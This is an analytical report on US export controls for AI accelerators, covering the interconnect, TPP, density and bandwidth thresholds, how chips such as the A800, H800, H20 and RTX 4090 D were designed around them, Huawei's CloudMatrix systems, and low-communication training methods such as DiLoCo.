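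V3 also wasn't trained over links like those in desk-side machines. The H800's NVLink joined eight chips and was about three times as fast as PCIe 5.0 and six times as fast as the RTX 4090's PCIe 4.0 connection. The InfiniBand links are a closer comparison, since they gave each GPU 50 GB/s, slightly less than PCIe 5.0. DeepSeek hid most of the expert traffic at that speed, so slow links don't necessarily rule out this kind of model. But each of the 2,048 GPUs had its own connection to a data-center network. A workstation whose gaming cards all share one office network connection has far less bandwidth for the same work.

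### What DeepSeek wanted from future hardware

Zhao and colleagues made a long list of suggestions to chip and network designers. Several concern the boundary between NVLink and InfiniBand:

- One network adapter should connect to both the scale-up and the scale-out network and forward data between them.
- A separate processor should handle communication, so that the GPU's own processing units can go back to computing.
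- Network hardware should copy a token to several destinations and add up the results on their way back.
- Hardware should compress data before sending it. DeepSeek tested a number format that was more accurate than standard 8-bit formats, but converting the numbers could add 50–100% to the cost of an exchange, so the team gave it up.
- CPUs should connect to GPUs through NVLink or something similar. When a GPU fetches stored data from CPU memory over PCIe, it can slow down the network traffic that uses the same bus.

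An ordinary H100 server would not have met any of these requests. Zhao and colleagues want faster links across more chips for serving users. For training, most of their complaints are about moving data between two separate networks, a problem NVIDIA's unrestricted customers also had.

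## Why did the 2023 revision drop the interconnect test?

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the A800 and H800 under export control by removing the interconnect bandwidth condition, which NVIDIA had designed the chips to avoid. In its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS said it dropped the condition in response to public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of the 2022 rule. It kept the speed threshold of 4,800 and added performance density, a chip's speed score per square millimeter of silicon.

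### How the new measures work

The revised ECCN 3A090 calls the speed score total processing performance (TPP) and gives a formula for it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets usually count this step as two operations. The A100's peak is 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which NVIDIA lists as 312 trillion operations. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its score under the 2022 rule.

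The bit length refers to the numbers the chip multiplies, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit running total counts as a 16-bit chip. If an integrated circuit has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP. As in 2022, the exporter uses the bit length that gives the highest score and leaves out any gain from the sparsity shortcut.

The other formula is:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimeters

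A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern processors. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding memory or cheap silicon from an old production line.

Paragraph .a of the new 3A090 covers the most powerful chips. It applies to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

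Paragraph .b covers chips in two lower bands. The first runs from a TPP of 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. The second includes any TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The bands overlap, so a grid is easier to read. A chip exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher band.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
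| Below 1,600 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | – | – | .b | .a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | – | .b | .b | .a |
| 4,800 or more | .a | .a | .a | .a |

NVIDIA gives die areas of 815 square millimeters for the V100, 826 for the A100 and 814 for the H100. The A800 and H800 have the same 16-bit speed as the A100 and H100 they derive from, and the calculation below assumes they also have the same die areas.

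| Chip | TPP | Density | NVLink, GB/s | 2022 rule (3A090) | 2023 rule (3A090) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 300 | Not covered | Not covered |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered by .a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered by .a |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered by .a |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered | Covered by .a |

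The A800 and H800 each meet both tests in paragraph .a, the one based on TPP alone and the one that includes density. The V100, which officials in 2022 had expected Chinese customers to make do with, remains outside 3A090.

The A100 exceeds the TPP threshold by 4% and the density threshold of 5.92 by 2%. BIS did not explain how it chose 5.92, but the narrow margin suggests that it again started from the A100.

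### What BIS gave as its reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had spent the year studying how well the 2022 controls worked, using public reports, comments and intelligence, and had learned that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. BIS did not name the chips or give any measurements in this explanation, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, slower links added about 3% to training time on the A800 and 17% on the H800.

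This finding implies only that a chip with 400 GB/s is nearly as useful as one with 600 or 900, not that links don't matter for training. BIS evidently still thought communication between chips was important, because in the same document it asked for technical ways to keep large numbers of chips from working together.

BIS could have lowered the link threshold instead of removing it, and did not say why it chose removal. If it had set the limit at 150 GB/s, the figure in its lower entry, 3A991.p, an H100 cut to just under that rate would send about 75 GB/s in each direction. In the same example, each chip would take 0.122 ms per token to send its data, compared with 0.020 ms over full NVLink, and training would take about 67% longer.

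That is a real handicap, but it assumes tensor parallelism with no overlap between computing and sending. Engineers could avoid most of the slowdown with pipeline parallelism, much as DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism on its H800s. They have no comparable way around a cut in computing speed. If a chip does half as much arithmetic per second, a buyer needs twice as many chips or twice as much time.

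A lower link threshold would also have been close to the bandwidth of ordinary computer hardware. PCIe 5.0 already carries 128 GB/s across both directions, and PCIe 6.0 doubles that.

BIS also rewrote the entry because the calculations were unclear. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 rule never defined "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. If a multiply-accumulate step counted as one operation, the A100's score would be 2,496, just over half the threshold. NVIDIA could not have counted this way, because exporters had to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's own literature, but a company whose brochures already did so might have.

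Another commenter noted that a programmable chip's capacity for communication and calculation depends on how the buyer configures it. BIS and its technical advisory committee considered writing a practical guide but decided to simplify the entry instead.

These complaints explain the new TPP formula better than they explain why BIS dropped the interconnect test. Most of them were about the speed score, which BIS kept in a clearer form. The commenter who found the transfer rate unclear had asked for a definition, which BIS could have supplied in a few sentences.

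### Why BIS added density

BIS was also worried that buyers could order a larger number of smaller data-center chips, each below the speed threshold, and combine them to match a restricted chip. Nobody needed this workaround while the interconnect test existed.

The density test covers many such designs because splitting a chip into equal parts doesn't change its density. Suppose a maker split the A100's design into three identical chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, about a third of the 4,800 threshold, and 275 square millimeters of silicon. Each chip's density would still be 6.0, so paragraph .a would cover it.

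If the chip were split into four, each piece would have a TPP of 1,248, and 3A090 does not cover chips below 1,600 at any density. An H100 would have to be split into ten chips to avoid the rule in the same way, and those chips would have to exchange data that now stays inside one. The 2023 version of 3A090 puts no limit on the links between them. BIS therefore made the workaround much less convenient without closing it completely.

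The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected to this part of the rule because it saw no logical reason to treat a data-center chip with a TPP below 4,800 more strictly for having a high density. BIS did have a reason, since it was concerned that buyers could combine small chips. But the association had found an inconsistency, because 3A090 doesn't cover a gaming chip with the same TPP and density, and a buyer could combine gaming chips too.

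### From "and" to "or"

Under the 2022 rule, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both the speed and the link conditions. Under the 2023 rule, a chip is controlled if it has a high TPP, or a moderate TPP with high performance density. A seller can no longer avoid the controls by reducing interconnect bandwidth, and instead has to offer less computing speed or spread it over more silicon.

For the H800, less speed would mean a drastic cut. On its 814 square millimeters, TPP would have to fall below 2,400 to leave 3A090 altogether, which is 15% of the chip's actual speed. (NVIDIA later took roughly this route with the H20.)

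Adding silicon can take a chip out of 3A090 by lowering its performance density, but only if its TPP is below 4,800. A data-center chip just under that figure would need a die area of more than 3,000 square millimeters to bring its density below 1.6. That is 3.6 times the area of an A100, for slightly less computing speed.

Sellers can still gain from small performance cuts near a threshold. If NVIDIA slowed an A100 by 4%, its TPP would fall just below 4,800 and its density to 5.8. The chip would move from paragraph .a to paragraph .b, and a sale to China would begin with a notification instead of a license application. BIS would still review the sale, whereas it could not review A800 sales under the 2022 version of 3A090.

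BIS revised 3A090.a again in a January 2025 rule and added a new Note 1, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

A year later, BIS again paired computing speed with a second measure, this time memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider licenses for China and Macau case by case for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip must be under both limits to qualify for this easier review, so a seller can't qualify a very fast chip by slowing only its memory. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both thresholds, so a seller could avoid the restriction by slowing only the interconnect.

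### A reply that contradicts the rule

One of BIS's replies in the 2023 document is puzzling. Under Topic 21, a commenter asked BIS to define the transfer rate, and BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" and that new technical notes would make it clearer.

The revised ECCN 3A090 contains no transfer rate. Its paragraphs mention only TPP and density, and its four technical notes explain only how to calculate those. Elsewhere in the document, BIS wrote that it was removing the old paragraph a, which had contained the 600 GB/s condition. The October 17 press release also announced the removal. Exporters have to follow the amended text of the regulations, so the reply did not preserve the interconnect test.

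The most likely explanation is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the Topic 21 reply for an earlier draft and forgot to change it. A similar mistake in the 2023 rule, which repeatedly referred readers to a Note 4 that did not exist, supports this. BIS explained in a 2024 set of corrections, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, that it had deleted the note during drafting without updating the references. The corrections to the chip rule don't mention Topic 21, so the explanation for that reply remains a guess. If it is right, BIS was still planning to keep some form of interconnect test fairly late in its work on the rule.

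### Where link tests survived

Link speed stayed on the export control list in one chip entry, ECCN 3A991.p, which mainly affects Iran, Syria and North Korea. The entry kept its link threshold of 150 GB/s as an alternative to its processing-speed threshold. BIS rewrote the entry's technical notes in 2023 to explain how to count operations, but still did not explain how to add up a transfer rate, which left the commenter's question unanswered for this entry.

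ECCN 4A003.g restricts equipment that combines the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link, counted in one direction. A 25 Gb/s network card would exceed that limit, but the entry excludes ordinary network controllers, internal buses and passive equipment such as cables.

Older entries with limits of 80 MB/s and 2.5 MB/s also remained. Unlike the earlier version of 3A090, none of these entries exempts fast chips with slow links.

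### A new boundary for consumer chips

Without the link condition, BIS needed another way to keep gaming cards out. The density criterion makes this harder, because newer production methods fit more computing into each square millimeter of any chip. By NVIDIA's figures, the RTX 4080, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 3,100 on a die of 379 square millimeters. Its density of about 8.2 is higher than the A100's, so paragraph .a would cover it if density and TPP were the only criteria.

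Note 2 to 3A090 excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the note was meant to keep the new thresholds from covering more and more chips outside data centers over time.

BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for consumer chips at or above 4,800, such as the RTX 4090. The exception also applies to the data-center chips in paragraph .b. An exporter who wants to ship to China notifies BIS and waits 25 days while the government decides whether the sale needs a license. The table below shows how the categories work for exports to China.

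| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | Notification |
| In .a because of density only | License | Outside 3A090 |
| In .b | Notification | Outside 3A090 |

BIS generally presumed that it would refuse a license for chips that needed one. To use the NAC license exception, an exporter usually needs a written purchase order, and the exception does not cover military buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 NAC notifications a year, compared with about 200 license applications from the rule's other changes.

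NAC is a license exception, but the Semiconductor Industry Association called it "effectively a new license requirement" because exporters still have to wait for the government's approval. According to *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of guidance from December 2023, exporters should not assume that BIS will routinely clear a sale when the 25 days end.

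In April 2024, BIS split the exception in two. NAC now covers sales that require a notification, and Advanced Computing Authorized covers those that do not, such as sales to some countries without a US arms embargo. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, NAC still excludes chips that meet paragraph .a and are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter".

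### Can a rule depend on how a company markets a chip?

The phrase "designed or marketed" refers to a company's intentions, whereas the 2022 link condition used a number from a datasheet. A number is easier to apply, but it also lets a seller see exactly what to change. NVIDIA needed only about a month to bring out the A800. A company trying to pass a chip off as a consumer product would have to change its advertising and probably its design and customers, since either data-center design or data-center marketing is enough to lose the exemption.

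Companies that design chips for data centers usually give them fast links, large memories and cooling suited to server racks, so a chip's design and marketing also reflect these technical differences. The phrase therefore partly replaces the old link test without setting a bandwidth threshold.

However, an exporter has to know what a data center is, and the 2023 rule did not define one. The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" through complex networking, computing and storage. That definition would include a company's modest server room if it were complex enough. The association also suggested adding technical limits, as in the definition of a supercomputer. BIS knew the wording was unsettled, because it asked the public how to define these chips more specifically.

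The association's other proposal was to exempt mass-market chips, meaning those that shops sell from stock without restriction and that buyers can install without much help. This test would be easier to apply to a gaming card. But the proposed text has no limit on computing speed, so it would exempt even the fastest gaming cards from notification. The association represents the companies that sell these chips, and they would benefit from the exemption.

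A chip's marketing also doesn't determine what buyers do with it. A company can design a card for gamers, advertise it only to them and forbid data-center use in its license terms, but a buyer can still put thousands of the cards in a warehouse.

The TPP limit in Note 2 reduces this risk. At 4,800 or above, an exporter who calls a chip a consumer product can at most file a notification instead of a license application. Since April 2024, exporters have had to include the chip's TPP and density in the notification, along with a datasheet or other document showing what the chip is designed for and how it is marketed. BIS can then check the claim before the sale.

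A consumer chip that scores below 4,800 needs no notification under 3A090, so the exporter alone judges whether it was designed for data centers. Such a chip could have 96% of the A100's score and, in principle, links as fast as an H100's. NVIDIA's gaming cards had no NVLink by 2023, and restoring it would be evidence of data-center design. Still, the 2022 rule gave chipmakers a clear numerical reason to keep links slow on their fastest consumer chips, and the reason they have under the 2023 rule is less certain.

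Whether NAC covers a complete computer depends on the market for the chip inside it, not the computer itself. Under the 2023 text, the DGX Station of 2026 would need a license for export to China even though it sits beside a desk, because its GPU is the type that NVIDIA puts in data-center racks. The GPU has 15 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit compute, which gives it a TPP of 60,000.

The RTX PRO 6000 is harder to classify. NVIDIA sells it in workstation and server editions that use the same processor, which has a TPP of about 8,000. If the workstation card counts as a separate product, its exporter could use NAC. If selling the server edition counts as marketing the processor for data centers, both cards would need a license. Both editions connect to other GPUs through PCIe 5.0, so the 2022 link condition would have left both outside 3A090.

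## What does a rule without an interconnect test catch and miss?

The 2023 version of ECCN 3A090 had no interconnect test, so it covered a gaming card with slow links but not a data-center chip with fast ones.

### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese version

The RTX 4090's TPP of about 5,285 is 10% above the limit of 4,800. In an October 2023 securities filing, NVIDIA listed the card with the A800 and H800 among the products the revised rule affected. Because it is a consumer card, it can be exported to China with only a notification, while the other two need a license.

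TPP makes the card look better for training than it is. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips, an RTX 4090 at 40% of its speed with 32-bit totals would compute for 0.79 ms per token and then take 0.29 ms to send its data. An A100 would need 0.42 ms and 0.03 ms. The gaming card would take 2.4 times as long, although its TPP is 6% higher. Slower computing causes about 60% of the delay and slower links about 40%. (In practice, eight of these cards would not have enough memory for the job.)

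In December 2023, NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384. If its speed fell in proportion, its TPP is about 4,710, just under the limit. Because it is a consumer chip, its density of about 7.7 doesn't matter, and sellers don't have to notify BIS. NVIDIA did the same in 2025 with the RTX 5090 D, whose advertised speed gives a TPP of 4,750.

Nine RTX 4090 Ds have the computing speed of eight RTX 4090s, so someone building a cluster from gaming cards needs only about an eighth more of them to make up for the cut. There was a case for covering the RTX 4090, because nothing rules out training on many linked gaming cards, but the same case applies to the RTX 4090 D, which remained legal to sell without notice.

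### A fast memory and fast links on a slow chip

The H20 is a data-center chip that NVIDIA designed for China after the 2023 rule. Its specification lists 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. On a die of 814 square millimeters, the same as the H100's, its performance density is 2.9. The H20 therefore falls just outside both bands of paragraph .b, which it would enter at a TPP of 2,400 or a performance density of 3.2.

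| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 15% |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 119% |
| NVLink (GB/s, both directions) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

For the H20, NVIDIA cut only what the rule measured. The 2022 rule would not have covered the chip either, because it applied only to chips with both fast links and a speed score of at least 4,800, and the H20 scored lower. A bandwidth test would have caught the H20 only if exceeding the bandwidth limit had been enough by itself to restrict a chip.

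The H20 is a poor chip for training. In the 70-billion-parameter example, it would take 0.89 ms per token to compute at 40% of its peak and 0.02 ms to send its data, so training would take six times as long as on H100s. It could probably run closer to its peak, since it rarely waits for memory or links, but even at 80%, training would take three times as long. Its fast NVLink contributes little, since cutting the links to the A800's 400 GB/s would add only about 3% to the training time at 40% of peak.

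Running a trained model, or inference, is different because chips spend much of that time reading parameters from memory. Eight H20s can read the example model's 140 GB in 4.4 ms, while eight H100s take 5.2 ms. According to IFP, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly its lead in memory bandwidth.

This lead depends on how many users the chips serve at once. At 40% of peak, the H20s need 0.30 ms of computing for each token in a batch, so with more than about 15 tokens they spend longer computing than reading the parameters. H100s reach that point at about 119 tokens. Long conversations raise both thresholds, because the chips must also read stored data for each user. The H20 is therefore strongest with small batches or long conversations, and it is slow at processing a new prompt, because the chips must handle many tokens together.

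IFP argues that inference now helps develop new models as well as serve customers. Developers use it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained toward the better ones. Newer models also use more computing to reason before they answer. If this is right, a rule that tests only training speed misses a growing part of what AI developers need. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to 3A090 as a third measure, or restricting data-center chips packaged with types of HBM that were already export-controlled.

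### Bandwidth limits return by letter

On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covers other chips that achieve the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to NVIDIA's description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). AMD's MI308 needed a license too. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

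The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the H20 was slower than NVIDIA's other chips but could still connect to memory and to other processors at high speed. IFP had calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one facility would reach the supercomputer threshold, so the 1.3 million chips that Chinese companies had ordered would have to be spread across around 500 data centers to stay below it.

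NVIDIA's description contains no numbers. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had given Chinese customers three limits, any one of which would trigger the license requirement:

- 1,400 GB/s of total memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

BIS sent the requirement to individual companies and did not publish these limits as a rule, but NVIDIA's later products are good evidence that the limits were real. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX6000D, a new chip for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the limit. The second version of the RTX 5090 D, released the same month, has 1,344 GB/s, compared with 1,792 GB/s for the first.

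The H20 exceeds these limits because of its memory bandwidth, which is nearly three times the memory limit. Its NVLink and PCIe 5.0 connections total 1,028 GB/s, below the interconnect limit of 1,100 GB/s. The H100's links have the same total, so the interconnect limit alone would not have covered it either. The combined limit on memory and link bandwidth is stricter on links. A chip just under the memory limit, like the RTX6000D, can have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth, half the 2022 threshold.

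The license requirement did not end H20 sales permanently. According to Fortune (2025), the government began issuing licenses in July, and a few of NVIDIA's Chinese customers received them. NVIDIA still recorded no H20 revenue from China for that quarter. The Trump administration also announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds, but it had not published a regulation for this by late August.

### The same numbers in Congress

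Members of Congress then put the limits into bills. The GAIN AI Act, which the House Rules Committee (2025) received as an amendment to the annual defense bill, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. According to Tom's Hardware, it included the same three bandwidth limits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress left the act out of the final defense package after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support.

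The US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a House bill introduced that December, would cover a chip that meets the TPP and density thresholds of 3A090 or reaches any of the same three bandwidth limits. A license for China would require 30 days' notice to two congressional committees, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The memory and interconnect limits also appear in S. 4456, a Senate bill, and all three limits appear in an amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June 2026.

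The December 2025 bill defines TPP and density by reference to 3A090 but does not define interconnect bandwidth. It doesn't specify whether to count one direction or both, or whether PCIe counts. This matters for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose NVLink carries 1,800 GB/s in both directions and 900 in one. (They would still be covered because of their TPP and memory.)

The bill also excludes every chip "not designed or marketed for use in data centers", however fast the chip is. The bill would therefore not cover the RTX 4090 and 5090, although the existing BIS rule would still require notification.

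The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act by November 2026. The White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through data centers abroad. In early December, according to Eastland, the last committee chairman who needed to consent agreed to include the act in the final defense package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed that package, so the three bandwidth limits were not law.

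### What is in force in December 2026

The TPP and density thresholds in 3A090 still decide whether a chip falls under that entry. Since January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed case-by-case license review for China for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips above either limit generally face a presumption of denial.

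BIS named the NVIDIA H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s. The MI325X is 1% below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose this threshold, like earlier ones, with particular products in mind.

The rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, but exporters must report it, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the figure before shipment. BIS also defined the term, as a commenter had requested after the 2022 rule. Interconnect bandwidth is the total in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including PCIe but excluding connections to other chips in the same package. This definition would exclude the NVLink-C2C connection inside the DGX Spark's central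 package, for instance. A related note requires exporters to count traffic to distant memory as memory bandwidth if they don't count it as interconnect bandwidth.

Case-by-case review is open only to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exporters must explain any changes to a chip's specifications since its launch. NVIDIA therefore could not use this route for a new chip designed to fit just under the limits, as the A800 and H20 were. Sales to China also cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers.

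NVIDIA had considered selling another chip in China, the B30A, with half the performance of its B300. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) estimated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. That implies a TPP of at least 28,000, which is too high for the easier review.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match a B300 with a TPP of about 56,000, compared first with the H20 and then with the H200. The gap in link bandwidth is twofold in both comparisons, because the B300 has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink and the H20 and H200 each have 900. Moving from the H20 to the H200 gives Chinese buyers nearly seven times the computing speed and 20% more memory bandwidth, but the same link bandwidth. They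 may not receive many H200s, however, because NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed ones to China, according to Eastland.

A newer rule tests whole data centers. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies remote access to computing power with an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, or fewer than three GB300 racks.

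According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold can also apply to several "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. This test depends on how the owner uses the connection, not on its bandwidth. The total counted toward the threshold is the same for 760 H200s with NVLink as for about 2,270 RTX 4090s on an ordinary network. The rule covers chips in 3A090 and some related entries, so it could also matter here that the H20 falls just below that entry's thresholds.

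### Many slower chips in one domain

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in a single scale-up domain. The table compares it with the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's leading rack when Huawei introduced its system in 2025. The specifications come from the two manufacturers, and the power figures are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Link bandwidth is the total for both directions.

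| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the domain | 384 | 72 |
| Dense 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | About 780 | 2,500 |
| Dense 16-bit speed of the system (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 |
| Total memory (TB) | 49 | 13 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 784 | 1,800 |
| Total link bandwidth (TB/s) | 301 | 130 |
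| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Each Huawei chip has less than a third of the speed of NVIDIA's and less than half of the link bandwidth. But the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips, which gives it 1.7 times the speed and 2.3 times the total link bandwidth of NVIDIA's system. It also draws 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much for each operation. It needs nearly 7,000 optical transceivers to carry data between its racks, whereas NVIDIA's system fits in a single rack and connects its chips with copper cable.

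In September 2025, Huawei announced a much larger successor for late 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips. Huawei puts its total speed at 8,000 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, about the same as 22 GB200 racks. Each chip has 2,000 GB/s of link bandwidth, slightly more than a GB200's. Huawei plans another system with 15,488 chips for 2027.

These figures are theoretical peaks, and IFP cites reports that the 910C has about 60% of the H100's inference performance. A very large domain may also help less than its size suggests, as *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* found for a dense model on about 8,000 GPUs.

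The 910C performs 780 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, more than twice the American limit. CloudMatrix therefore does not show that a buyer can build such a system from chips below the American thresholds. The United States cannot stop Huawei from selling its own chips in China, so the thresholds affect the company mainly through foreign factories and suppliers. IFP reports that Huawei obtained over two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies and stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its export. In 2025, IFP estimated that these stocks might be enough for about one million 910Cs. That many chips would fill about 2,600 CloudMatrix systems.

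The two generations do show how little one can tell about a system from its chip's TPP. By Huawei's figures, the Atlas 950's chip has a TPP of about 8,000, a third less than the 910C's, but its links are about 2.5 times as fast and its domain is 21 times as large.

### Where each test goes wrong

The next table applies three tests to chips for which the results differ, and includes the V100 and H100 for comparison. Link bandwidth includes PCIe and counts both directions. The last column applies only the three bandwidth limits.

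| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) | 2022: speed and links | 2023: TPP and density | Bandwidth limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 900 | 332 | – | – | – |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 1,008 | 64 | – | Covered | – |
| A800 | 4,992 | About 2,000 | 464 | – | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1,028 | – | – | Covered |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1,028 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

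The 2022 test did not cover gaming cards, but sellers could avoid it by slowing only the chip-to-chip links. A test of computing speed alone prevents that, but it covers a gaming card along with data-center chips and misses chips like the H20, whose value lies in moving data.

Bandwidth limits that apply regardless of a chip's processing speed catch the H20, but they can also restrict chips that have little to do with AI. AMD's Venice server processor, a general-purpose CPU, has up to 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth, above the 1,400 GB/s limit. Network switch chips, which the 2022 rule left out, far exceed 1,100 GB/s. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers any data-center chip that exceeds a bandwidth limit and has at least one "digital processing unit". Depending on how BIS interprets that phrase, ordinary network equipment could need a license.

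None of the three tests measures how many chips the links can join, so an H100 gets the same result in a server of eight as it would in a domain of thousands.

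## Can large models be trained over slow links?

Ordinary data parallelism is impractically slow over slow links. In the earlier example with 128 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, the chips compute for 4.3 seconds per step and would then need 280 seconds to sum their gradients over 1 Gb/s connections. Low-communication training removes most of this delay by letting the copies train independently for a while before they synchronize. It is the main challenge to the claim that only machines with fast links can train large models.

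### One exchange every 500 steps

Most later work builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Several workers take part. Each worker is a chip or a group of chips with its own full copy of the model, and all of them repeat this cycle:

1. Every worker starts from the same parameters.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, usually 500, without contacting the others. It uses a standard optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.
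3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, which gives the accumulated change from all 500 steps.
4. The workers exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. It uses momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.
6. Every worker receives the updated parameters and starts again.

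DiLoCo exchanges about as much data each time as ordinary data parallelism, but 500 times less often. In the 128-copy example, 500 steps take about 36 minutes of computing, and the 280-second exchange adds 13%. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 201 days instead of more than 31 years. This assumes that a DiLoCo step improves the model as much as an ordinary step, which is harder to establish than the reduction in traffic.

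Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compute and time are relative to a single worker.

| Method | Compute | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | None | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, ordinary data parallelism | 8 | 1 | Every step | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8 | 1 | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
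| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary data parallelism with the same compute. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, and going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much compute while lowering perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

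*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) examines how the method scales. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the paper's tables imply that going from one worker to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in workers has the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times the compute of a centralized run. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, but even needing six times the compute would not stop a determined government.

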